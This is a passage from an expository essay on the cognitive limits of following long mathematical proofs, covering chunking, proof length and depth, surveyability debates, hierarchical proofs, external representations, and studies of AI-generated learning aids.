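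Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the idea to reading and other everyday skills in "Long-Term Working Memory" (1995). Long-term working memory is the part of long-term memory that a skilled person can use as if it were working memory, because a few cues in working memory lead straight to it. They drew on experiments that interrupted readers partway through a text with unrelated material. When the readers went back to the text, they read the next sentence a fraction of a second more slowly and understood it as well as before. The interruption had filled their working memory with other things, so they could not have been holding the story there.

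Gobet and Simon object to the way Ericsson and Kintsch apply this theory to chess. In that version, a master has a retrieval structure with a place for each of the 64 squares. A master who could quickly attach any piece to any square should also remember random boards well, but masters usually remember only a handful of the pieces. Template theory avoids this problem because a random board almost never matches a template. The objection is about what kind of structure chess masters use. In both theories, knowledge of a field lets people store new information about it quickly.

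Someone reading a long proof in her own field can therefore set aside an intermediate result and return to it an hour later without starting again. In an unfamiliar field, she has less knowledge to connect the result to, and she is closer to the working memory limit of about four chunks.

### Training working memory itself

Companies that sell memory training have promised a more general improvement. In a typical exercise, people compare each item in a sequence with the one two or three places earlier, and the task gets harder as they improve. If this training increased working memory capacity in general, people should also get better at reasoning and reading.

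Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence or Other Measures of "Far Transfer"*. Trained people improved on other tests of working memory, but they showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic over people who had spent the time on a different activity. That comparison matters because people who expect to improve may try harder on the second test. Studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in these other abilities.

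*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Giovanni Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, including ones on video games, music and chess lessons. The average effect on skills far removed from those trained was about zero after correction for placebo effects and publication bias. People can learn a great deal about a particular subject, but there is little evidence that such training helps them follow arguments in general.

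### How many chunks fit into a career

Chunking requires material with recurring patterns and years of exposure to them. A chess master can do little with a random board because most of its arrangements are new to him and will never come up again. An incompressible string, such as a record of coin tosses, is even harder to chunk. Faloon could remember random digits only because he could read almost any group of four as a running time, an age or a date. These associations had nothing to do with why the digits came in that order, so they didn't help him understand the sequence.

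Experts can also learn the patterns from AI systems. Grandmasters have learned some from the chess program AlphaZero. But if an AI system uses an elaborate construction in one proof and nobody uses it again, mathematicians will have few chances to become familiar with it.

As for exposure, Simon and Chase estimated that an expert needs about 10,000 hours of practice, or ten years. The figure of 8 seconds for a new chunk gives a rough ceiling on what anyone could learn in that time:

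3,600 seconds per hour ÷ 8 seconds per chunk = 450 chunks per hour

450 chunks per hour × 10,000 hours = 4.5 million chunks

A 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours. Someone who learned a new chunk every 8 seconds of that time and never forgot one would have 36 million chunks, a ceiling nobody could reach.

The chess estimates suggest a much slower pace. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly as many as the words an educated adult knows. Learning that many in 10,000 hours means learning 5 an hour. Gobet and Simon later needed a model with 300,000 chunks to approximate masters' performance, which would mean learning 30 an hour. At these rates, a person would learn between 400,000 and 2.4 million chunks in an 80,000-hour career.

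If each of the 76,000 lines in the compact Riemann proof required one new chunk, a reader would need about 2,500 hours at the faster rate and 15,200 at the slower one, or between 15 months and seven and a half years of full-time work. The assumption of one chunk per line is invented and probably too pessimistic for a number theorist, who already knows much of the material. On these assumptions the proof would fit into one career, but a person could study only a few such proofs in a lifetime if each used its own set of concepts.

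Working memory can hold only a limited number of chunks, but this doesn't limit how much each chunk can contain, because one good concept can replace thousands of separate facts.

### The burden of knowledge

Each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones examined this problem in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). In his model, inventors respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly, and those who specialise depend more on colleagues. He tested this with American patent records and found that, over time, inventors were older when they obtained their first patent, kept more closely to one field and worked in larger teams.

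Jones compared fields in the same period and found that inventors in fields with more to learn were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but were barely older at their first patent. People seem to cope with a large field mostly by learning a smaller part of it. The field can then keep growing, but fewer of its members can understand a result that draws on all of it.

In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that the age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

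One reply is that later generations don't have to follow the same route as the discoverers. In the 1660s, very few people could calculate the area under an arbitrary curve, and their methods were difficult. Students now learn to do it at school, because calculus replaced many separate tricks with a few general rules. Astronomers no longer have to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles before studying the orbits of the planets. Better concepts replace old chunks with fewer, more useful ones, and textbooks put them in an order that people can learn.

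This reply explains why the burden grows more slowly than the amount of published knowledge, but it doesn't refute Jones. The people in his data already had textbooks and modern concepts, and they still started later. Some of the delay may have other causes, such as the time young scientists spend waiting for permanent jobs. His evidence also comes mostly from inventors and laboratory scientists rather than mathematicians.

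The trend is also slow. At six years per century, it would take more than 300 years to use up half of a 40-year career. But Jones measured it when people were making the discoveries, so each discovery came with at least one person who could begin to teach it. AI systems can now produce results that nobody is yet able to teach. They may also help write textbooks, so the time it takes to reach the frontier will depend on whether good explanations appear as quickly as new proofs.

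## How long and how deep an argument people can follow

Even with a good textbook, people can find an argument too long to get through in the time they have, or too deep to follow. The *length* of an argument is the number of its steps. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Someone who keeps a running total makes a chain 1,023 additions deep, because each addition uses the total so far. If she adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the 512 results in pairs, and so on, she still does 1,023 additions, but the longest chain has only ten.

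### A reading lifetime

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, which combines 190 studies of 18,573 people. At that speed, someone who read for 8 hours a day, 300 days a year, for 60 years would get through

238 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 300 days × 60 years ≈ 2.06 billion words,

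or about 20,000 books of 100,000 words each. Hardly anyone reads a proof that fast. If each step took a minute to check, the same 60 years would be enough for 8.6 million steps.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the speed of human behaviour more generally, at about 10 bits a second. They count the different outcomes a person could have chosen or told apart in a given time, and express that number in bits. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and a champion who solved one blindfolded had first looked at it for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits a second.

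These figures depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper comparing speech with animal communication, cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for speech measured by its sounds and 13 measured by its words. Zheng and Meister's own table gives 28 to 45 for reading. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including these would make the rate vastly higher. He found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, the kind that matters for following a proof.

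*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the rate covers only choices that affect the outcome of a task, which is a more serious problem for the present question. A theorem stated in 100 characters carries about 100 bits, so at this rate a person could take it in within ten seconds, but she might need a month to understand it. The rate is useful as a generous upper limit on how much text one person can read. At 10 bits a second, the 60 years of reading come to about 650 megabytes.

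### Small errors over many steps

A reader can also make mistakes. If she judges each step correctly with probability p, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% reliability, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of judging a million steps correctly, she would need an error rate of no more than about one in ten million per step.

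The chance that a theorem with a 1,000-step proof is false is lower than 63%, because many slips are harmless and mathematicians can often repair a faulty step without changing the conclusion. Rereading helps too. If a second person has the same error rate and makes her mistakes independently, both will misjudge a given step one time in a million, and there is a 99.9% chance that they won't both misjudge the same step in all 1,000 steps. In 1739, David Hume similarly wrote that a mathematician grows more confident in a proof each time he runs through it, and more confident still when his friends approve.

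Different readers tend to miss the same mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that was a few pages long, and it took eleven years for Percy Heawood to find the error. Kempe's readers had time to check every step, but they missed the error because the faulty step looked right.

### Levels that stay open

Depth doesn't always make an argument hard. In a long chain, a reader can finish one step, keep its result and forget how she got there. It is much harder when she must leave one level unfinished while she deals with another inside it. Compare these sentences:

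*The student cited the theorem that needed the lemma that was false.*

*The lemma that the theorem that the student cited needed was false.*

Both sentences describe the same situation. In the first, each clause is almost complete when the next begins. In the second, the reader meets three nouns before the first verb and has to remember them to match each with its verb. Linguists call this centre-embedding. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) notes that people often misunderstand sentences with two such nested clauses or judge them ungrammatical. People can also overlook a missing verb. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English readers accepted these sentences about as readily when the middle verb was left out, as in "The lemma that the theorem that the student cited was false".

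The linguist Fred Karlsson collected 119 real examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. None went deeper than three levels in writing, and speech had almost none. Writers go a little further when they add clauses at the end of a sentence. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* reports that they avoid going beyond three levels in simple styles and five in complex ones, with each further level about seven times rarer than the one before. These findings describe what people choose to write, so they don't show exactly where comprehension fails. Experiments could show that, but the pilot study by Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, had only 24 volunteers. For sentences that described plausible events, they answered 39% of questions correctly at three levels and 72% at four. The improvement is probably due to chance, because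 there was only one sentence at each level and three readers per sentence.

### What others think others think

Beliefs can be nested in a similar way, as when Amy has a view about what Ben thinks Carol believes. Researchers long thought people were unusually good at following such chains, and some experiments suggested they could manage five or more levels. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues suspected that participants were answering correctly without following the whole chain. When they revised the questions to prevent this, accuracy at level five fell from 80% to 17% (*Is recursive "mindreading" really an exception to limitations on recursive thinking?*, 2023).

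*Beyond Belief Nesting* (Shanshan You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how such shortcuts arise. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch someone put a cake in a cupboard. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" names four people, but the answer depends on only one event. If Ben leaves and Amy then moves the cake to the fridge, two events matter. Moving the cake settles what Amy believes, while putting it in the cupboard settles what she thinks Ben believes. The paper counts the separate events that a question depends on and calls the total its *effective order*.

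By this measure, many older tests were much easier than they looked. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order questions, but You and colleagues found that no statement in that test had an effective order above three. They then wrote questions that actually depended on four or five events, and people answered about 9% of them correctly. This was a small pilot with three stories that participants could not reread, so part of the difficulty was remembering what had happened.

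Wilson and colleagues also gave some people large bonuses, unlimited time and a strategy for working through the levels. Accuracy at level five rose to 45%, compared with 15% for the unaided group. The aided group still failed more often than not, but the limit in these experiments comes at least partly from effort and method.

Economists have studied nested reasoning with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and one step later it is about 15. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in 1995, guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and very few people chose 0, the number that repeated steps approach. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong later found that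 an average of about one and a half steps fitted the results of many games.

Stopping at two steps may still be sensible, since anyone who chooses 0 loses if the others choose higher numbers. Marina Agranov and her co-authors found in 2012 that people reasoned further when they believed they were playing against graduate students, so the number of steps depends on what players expect of one another as well as on how far they can reason.

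The game also shows how a person can get past a limit on depth. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If nobody guesses higher than 67, two-thirds of the average can't be more than 44. Each round of this reasoning multiplies the ceiling by two-thirds, so if everyone reasons this way, the only guess left is 0. A student who sees that every step is the same has understood an unlimited number of them without following each one.

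### Proofs too long to survey

Many mathematical arguments are less repetitive. The four-colour theorem became the standard example, although its basic method is easy to explain. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider one with as few countries as possible. If it contains a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to nothing gives a smaller map, which needs only four colours. When the country is put back, its neighbours use at most three of the four colours, so one is free for it, and the original map didn't need five. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot contain such a country.

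The configurations that Appel and Haken checked by computer in 1976 are arrangements of countries. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) puts their number at 1,936. Any smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one of them, and the computer ruled out each one with a more elaborate version of the argument above. A reader can understand this plan completely without knowing why any particular arrangement fails. In a 1978 lecture that Gamburd quotes, Haken said that the computer could print the full proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

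In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He said that earlier proofs had all been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could verify them from beginning to end, but nobody could do that with this one. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician named Simon, who wins everyone's trust with proofs they can follow and then announces results whose proofs are too long for them. Mathematicians start to accept steps because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko argued that accepting a step because of a computer's output is the same kind of reasoning, and makes mathematical knowledge depend partly on experiment.

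Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters because it lets us check whether something is a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. A computer gives us another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that people who calculate by hand already rely on experience when they trust their memory, eyesight and arithmetic. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that someone can rely on a computer, just as they can rely on another person, without making the theorem an experimental result.

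Teller's reply seems right about correctness. The part of Appel and Haken's proof worked out by hand ran to hundreds of pages and contained errors that had to be fixed, so leaving out the computer would not have made the proof easy to survey. Simon is a better comparison for superhuman reasoning than for the computer of 1976, because Appel and Haken knew exactly what they had asked the computer to do and why. Nobody on Earth knows why Simon's proofs work, and checking them another way would not explain it.

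The human-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups is too long for one reader. A finite simple group is a finite system of symmetries that doesn't break down into smaller ones, much as a prime number doesn't factor. According to the theorem, every such group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Around a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof in hundreds of articles, and Yu and Jia put its length at about ten thousand journal pages. At 500 words a page, just reading the words would take one person about 350 hours. If she needed a day for each page, as she might for a difficult one, she would need 33 years.

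Specialists working on the classification of finite simple groups understood the list of groups, the overall strategy and their own parts of the proof. Because the work was divided, they could be mistaken about which parts were finished. Daniel Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one large case relied on an unpublished, incomplete manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed that case in 2004, adding about 1,200 pages.

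The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof, partly joint work with Samuel Ferguson, consisting of around 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculations. Hales scored each possible cluster of spheres by how tightly it packs, reduced the problem to several thousand kinds of cluster, and used the computer to show that none beat the known best. As Gamburd notes, one person could explain this strategy to another.

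The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They could follow its main ideas, and after about four years they said they were 99% certain that it was correct but could not certify it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that they had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, which finished checking the proof with proof assistants in 2014. Yu and Jia describe the formal proof as about half a million lines of code, which expand to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At the 1,000 steps an hour they suggest, a person would get through 144 million steps in a 60-year reading life.

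The proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has much less argument to follow. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The possible case is easy to check, because they published a colouring that anyone can test. To prove the impossible case, their program had to rule out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825. Although it eliminated enormous groups of colourings at a time, the record of its work took up 200 terabytes.

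Reading the full record at 10 bits a second would take about 300,000 lifetimes of reading. Heule and his co-authors also made a 68-gigabyte file from which a computer can rebuild the record, and reading that would take about 100 lifetimes. File size exaggerates the task, since much of the content may be predictable. People understand how the problem became a search, why the search covers every case and what the checker does, but they cannot say what is special about 7,825, except that the search ran out of colourings there. Gamburd recalls Henri Poincaré's image of someone rich and mad enough to pay assistants to verify a theorem case by case. Poincaré thought the purpose of a proof was to make such checking unnecessary, but this proof consists largely of case-by-case checking.

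### Lemmas and hierarchical proofs

Mathematicians manage long arguments by dividing them into lemmas. A lemma is a statement proved separately, so that others can use it without going through its proof again. A reader who has accepted the lemma can forget the proof and remember one sentence.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed in the 1990s that mathematicians should write whole proofs hierarchically, building on an earlier suggestion by Uri Leron. The top level of a *hierarchical proof* has a few statements that together imply the theorem. Each statement has its own short proof at the next level down, and so on until the steps are obvious. In the proof that √2 is irrational, the top level might say that p is even, that q is even, and that this contradicts the assumption that √2 = p/q in lowest terms. Readers who doubt that p is even can read the proof of that statement, which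 uses p² = 2q² and the fact that 2 is prime, and other readers can skip it.

A person can hold about four statements in mind at once. If each statement in a proof rests on four others, fourteen levels are enough for 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, elementary steps. To follow one line of the argument from the theorem to the bottom, a reader needs to read only 56 statements, four at each level. She also doesn't have to remember all fourteen levels at once, as she would in a nested sentence, because each statement specifies what its own proof has to establish.

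Lemmas make errors easier to find, although they do not by themselves reduce the number of errors. Fifty lemmas of 20 steps each still add up to 1,000 steps, and at 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of no slip is 37%. But each lemma has about a 98% chance of being free of slips, different people can check different lemmas, and testing a false lemma on an example may reveal the error.

There is some evidence that hierarchy helps readers get an overview of an argument, but less that it helps them understand it in other ways. Evan Fuller and colleagues found that students given structured proofs were better at recognising a good summary than those given ordinary proofs, but showed no general gain in comprehension.

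The method works badly when a proof has no useful middle level. In the four-colour proof, the statement "none of these 1,936 arrangements can occur" is short, but it rests directly on 1,936 separate cases. A reader can understand the statement and still have no reason to believe it except that every case worked. Sometimes a lemma needs so many conditions that its statement is as hard to grasp as its proof. Some arguments, like the bar-graph problems, can't be divided without losing the connection that explains the result.

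Yu and Jia worry that AI systems will often produce proofs without any helpful hierarchy, and that some of these may be impossible to shorten much. Their evidence is limited. Logicians have shown that some theorems have no short proof within a given system of axioms, but they haven't shown that the theorems AI systems prove are among them. An unreadable list of elementary steps is also poor evidence that a proof lacks structure. Flyspeck produced a list of hundreds of millions of steps from a human argument of a few hundred pages, whose structure Hales had been explaining to people since 1998.

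## Notation, diagrams and other external aids

Readers of a hierarchical proof don't have to remember all its levels, because they can look back at the page. The page is an *external representation*, which is any notation, diagram, model or program that holds part of someone's reasoning outside their head.

External representations store intermediate results, which frees working memory for the next step, and they put information that people need at the same time in one place. Some let people see a fact they would otherwise have to work out, and others let them apply a rule without thinking about why it works.

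### One game in two forms

Two players take turns choosing an unused number from 1 to 9. The first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins.

Suppose Anna starts with 5, Ben takes 9 and Anna takes 8. She now needs a 2, since 5 + 8 + 2 = 15, so Ben takes it. He then needs a 4, since 9 + 2 + 4 = 15, so Anna takes that. It is Ben's turn. Can he still avoid losing?

To find out, Ben has to go through the pairs. With his 9 and 2 he needs a 4, which Anna has. With her 5 and 8 Anna needs a 2, which he has. But she can also complete her 4 and 5 with a 6, or her 4 and 8 with a 3, and both are free. Ben can take only one of them, so he has lost.

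The numbers also fit into a magic square:

| 4 | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 6 |

Every row, column and diagonal of the square adds up to 15. There are only eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers from 1 to 9, and the square has eight lines, so the winning sets are exactly the lines and the game is equivalent to noughts and crosses. Anna has the centre and both left-hand corners, and needs one more cell to complete either the left column or one of the diagonals. Anyone who has played noughts and crosses can see that Ben is beaten.

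The square also shows Ben's mistake. The centre is on four lines, each corner on three and each of the other cells on two. Ben answered Anna's 5, the centre, with 9, which is on an edge. Any even number would have given him a corner and, with good play, a draw.

Herbert Simon used this game in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. *Transparent representation* quotes the extreme form of his view, that solving a problem "simply means representing it so as to make the solution transparent".

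The two forms of the game contain the same information. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations *informationally equivalent* if a person could infer everything in one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. For people, the two forms are only informationally equivalent. For a computer program with a list of the eight winning sets, they would be about equally easy, because the program doesn't use the visual pattern of three cells in a row.

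### Roman and positional numerals

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, give a more familiar example: 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII. In our numerals, the calculation takes four products and a sum:

3 × 7 = 21

70 × 7 = 490

3 × 20 = 60

70 × 20 = 1,400

21 + 490 + 60 + 1,400 = 1,971

In place-value notation, a digit's position shows its power of ten, so a pupil can work out products like 70 × 20 from the single-digit multiplication table. The pupil multiplies 7 by 2 and writes the result two places further to the left.

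LXXIII has six symbols and XXVII has five, so multiplying symbol by symbol takes 30 products. For example, L times X is D and L times V is CCL. The products contain 32 symbols in all (two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is), which the pupil must then exchange for larger ones until she reaches MDCCCCLXXI. Roman numerals do have one advantage, a smaller multiplication table. Excluding multiplication by one, it has at most 21 products to learn, compared with 36 for our digits. The Romans usually did their sums on counting boards and used the numerals to record the results.

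Positional notation lets people calculate without thinking about what each mark means. In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances by this kind of saving, since attention is scarce and people should keep it for where they need it. But a pupil can get the right answer to a long multiplication without knowing why the second line moves one place to the left. A pupil who does understand can also explain that if people counted in eights, the line would still move one place, but the move would multiply by 8 instead of 10.

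### What a diagram saves

Larkin and Simon compared words and diagrams on a physics problem with two weights, three pulleys and some ropes. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that goes over pulley A, and the other end helps hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which goes over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C also helps hold up the second weight. The task is to find how much heavier the second weight is than the first if nothing moves.

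Few people can follow this description without drawing it, although the reasoning is simple. If the first weight is 1, its rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A. The pulley therefore pulls down on the second rope with a force of 2, which is the tension all along that rope. Two strands of the second rope hold up pulley C with a total force of 4. The second weight hangs from pulley C and the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

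Larkin and Simon modelled someone solving a physics problem from a list of facts. At each step, the model searched the list for facts that matched a rule of physics, and it examined 138 items in seven steps. When they arranged the same facts by location in a diagram, the model needed almost no search, because each step used facts at or next to the current location. The figure of 138 depends on how the model was assumed to search, so it is only a rough guide to how much a diagram would reduce searching for people.

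Diagrams can also let readers see things they would otherwise have to infer. Two parallel lines and a third line crossing them form eight angles. A geometry problem may describe the lines without naming the angles, but anyone who draws the lines can see them. Economists use graphs in much the same way. Demand slopes down, supply slopes up, and the price is where they cross. A tax of k on each item raises the supply curve by k, and a reader can see that the new crossing point is higher than the old one, but by less than k.

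The graph makes the direction of the change obvious. Algebra takes longer but also gives the exact size. If demand is P = a − bQ and supply is P = c + dQ, the tax changes supply to P = c + k + dQ. Setting supply equal to demand before and after the tax shows that the quantity falls by k/(b + d), so the price rises by bk/(b + d), which is less than k whenever d is positive.

Readers have to learn to use a notation or a diagram. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but Larkin and Simon suggest that diagrams are of little use to students who haven't learned to make inferences from them. They also point out that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters has great difficulty reading Russian in Roman letters.

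Researchers have been less sure how diagrams help people than how they help a model. In *External Cognition* (1996), Mike Scaife and Yvonne Rogers quoted a complaint that no one had a clear idea of how pictures help people understand a text, and they thought the complaint applied to graphics in general.

### The same puzzle with cups, oranges and monsters

Experimenters can use puzzles to test how much the form of a problem matters, because they can change a puzzle's form and keep everything else the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks can be arranged in 27 ways.

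Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon wrote other versions of the Tower of Hanoi in 1985, including some about monsters holding globes of different sizes. Each arrangement of disks corresponded to an arrangement of globes, and each legal move in one puzzle to a legal move in the other. People still took about 16 times as long to solve the hardest version as the original with disks, partly because its rules took up more working memory.

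Zhang and Norman tested this explanation by giving 18 students a puzzle with a story about a waitress. The puzzle had three rules: move one object at a time, move an object only to a place where it will be the largest, and move only the largest object from any place. In one version, the objects were oranges on plates, and the students had to memorise all three rules. In another, the objects were rings on poles, and the students memorised only the first two rules because they couldn't take a ring from under another one. In the last, the objects were full cups of coffee, and the students memorised only the first rule because putting a smaller cup on a larger one would have spilled the coffee.

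The students took longest and made the most mistakes with the oranges. They were fastest with the coffee, though the difference between coffee and rings was small enough to be due to chance. Every mistake broke a rule that the students had memorised, not one built into the objects. The coffee also seems to have helped them plan. In 16 of 18 games they put the smallest cup in its final place first, which is a good strategy, but they did the equivalent in only 11 of 18 games with the oranges.

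When Zhang and Norman asked the students afterwards to state the built-in rules, few could, though they had followed them perfectly. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) similarly reports that people who had solved one version of the puzzle did no better on their first attempt at another, and improved only by the third. A good external representation had helped people solve a puzzle without giving them an idea they could use elsewhere.

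### An abacus in the head

On a Japanese abacus, each column represents one digit, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. A person who wants to add larger numbers can use a longer frame. Some children practise until they can calculate by moving imaginary beads.

In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who calculated using an imagined abacus. The children seemed to store the abacus as separate columns and could manage only about three or four at a time, which is close to the number of coloured squares that adults can remember after a brief look. Each column worked as a chunk, so a child who imagined four columns was keeping track of 20 beads, but training did not give her many more columns. Talking or listening disrupted the children's calculations relatively little, which suggests that they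 were using an image and not silently reciting numbers.

The skill also takes a long time to learn. In *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction*, Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues (2018) taught it to first- and second-grade pupils and advised caution about using it to improve their maths in the short term.

A child with a wooden abacus can work with ten columns as reliably as with three. When she imagines the abacus instead, she works faster but has to hold the columns in working memory.

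### Otto's notebook

According to the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a tool can be part of a person's mind while it remains outside the head. Their paper "The Extended Mind" (1998) describes two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook, so he looks up the address and sets off too. The argument runs as follows:

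1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to use.
2. What made this information a belief was its role in her life. It was available to guide what she said and did.
3. The address in the notebook has the same role for Otto. He always carries the notebook, can find the address easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote it down because he had accepted it as true.
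4. If two things have the same role in people's thinking, we shouldn't treat them differently just because one is inside the head and the other outside.

Otto therefore also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the notebook is part of his mind.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can affect a person's thinking all the time without being part of it. They also argue that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert denies that a notebook has the same role as memory. If Inga hears that the museum has moved, she may realise at once that it is now too far from the restaurant where she planned to have lunch. Otto can cross out the old address, but his entry about lunch stays the same until he reads it and makes the connection. Clark replies that the roles need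 to match only roughly. A rough match may be enough for believing an address, but understanding depends much more on such connections.

Suppose Otto copies the proof that √2 is irrational into his notebook. He can produce any line of it on request, and perhaps he counts as believing each one. But if someone asks what would happen with 4 in place of 2, the notebook doesn't contain the answer, and he has to work out which step fails. Even if the notebook is part of his mind, having the proof in it does not make him understand it.

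If someone with a pencil and a diagram can say why a result holds, answer new questions about what would change and apply the idea to another problem, she understands it with those aids. It would be unreasonable to require her to explain it without them, because many mathematicians would fail that test on their own theorems.

One objection is that she could pass the test by reading out an AI system's answers to all these questions, as someone might pass an oral exam with a professor whispering in her ear. Unlike reading out answers, using a diagram requires her to decide what to draw and work out what follows from it. There is no sharp line between the two cases, since a calculator also supplies answers, but it matters how much of the reasoning is hers.

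Another objection is that someone who can use an idea only with an aid may not think of it when the aid is absent, even when it would solve the problem in front of her. This narrows her understanding, since using an idea in other situations is part of understanding it, but doesn't remove it.

### Interactive and AI-generated aids

A program can show a reader what would happen if one part of a drawing were different, whereas a drawing on paper stays the same. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports an early experiment in which people who could move things on a screen solved one of the monster puzzles in half the time that people needed with pencil and paper. One likely advantage, described in Alan Blackwell's review *Diagrams about Thoughts about Thoughts about Diagrams*, is that users immediately see the consequences of each action and don't have to work them out.

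In their 2017 essay "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence", Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen proposed using AI to create new aids of this kind. They contrasted handing a problem to a machine with using the machine to find new operations that people could learn to think with. In one example, a model trained on thousands of typefaces let a user make a whole alphabet bolder with one control, which adjusted the shape of each letter as well as thickening the strokes. They hoped designers who used such controls would come to think in terms of them. The essay included working prototypes but no experiment to show that this happened.

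AI systems can now build an interactive page to answer a single question. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in 2025 that people much preferred these pages to ordinary text answers from a language model, though they liked pages made by human experts slightly more. People may like an explanation that teaches them little, so their preference is only weak evidence that the pages help them understand.

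Google also ran a learning experiment in 2025 with 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. Half studied a textbook chapter on the adolescent brain in an ordinary digital reader. The others used Learn Your Way, which turned the chapter into slides, audio lessons, diagrams and text with built-in quizzes. On a test a few days later, the Learn Your Way group scored 78% and the digital reader group 67%. The quizzes may explain much of the difference, because people remember material better after being tested on it. The study was also small, and Google made the system it was testing.

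Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how students perform after losing access to AI. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some of them with GPT-4, and then took an exam without it. Students who had used an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but did 17% worse in the exam. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and withheld the answers. They did 127% better in practice than the students without AI, and about as well in the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. A newer model would presumably give fewer wrong answers, but it could do just as much of the students' work for them.

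All of this was school material, and many teachers knew which parts were important. When an AI system produces a new proof, there may be nobody who can say what a diagram should show. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof was an attempt to build an aid under these conditions, and readers still had to look elsewhere wherever it left a hypothesis unproved.

### What the reader still has to do

An external aid can show a person any number of facts, but she has to relate them to one another herself. The participants who failed to understand interactions between five variables could see the graphs the whole time.

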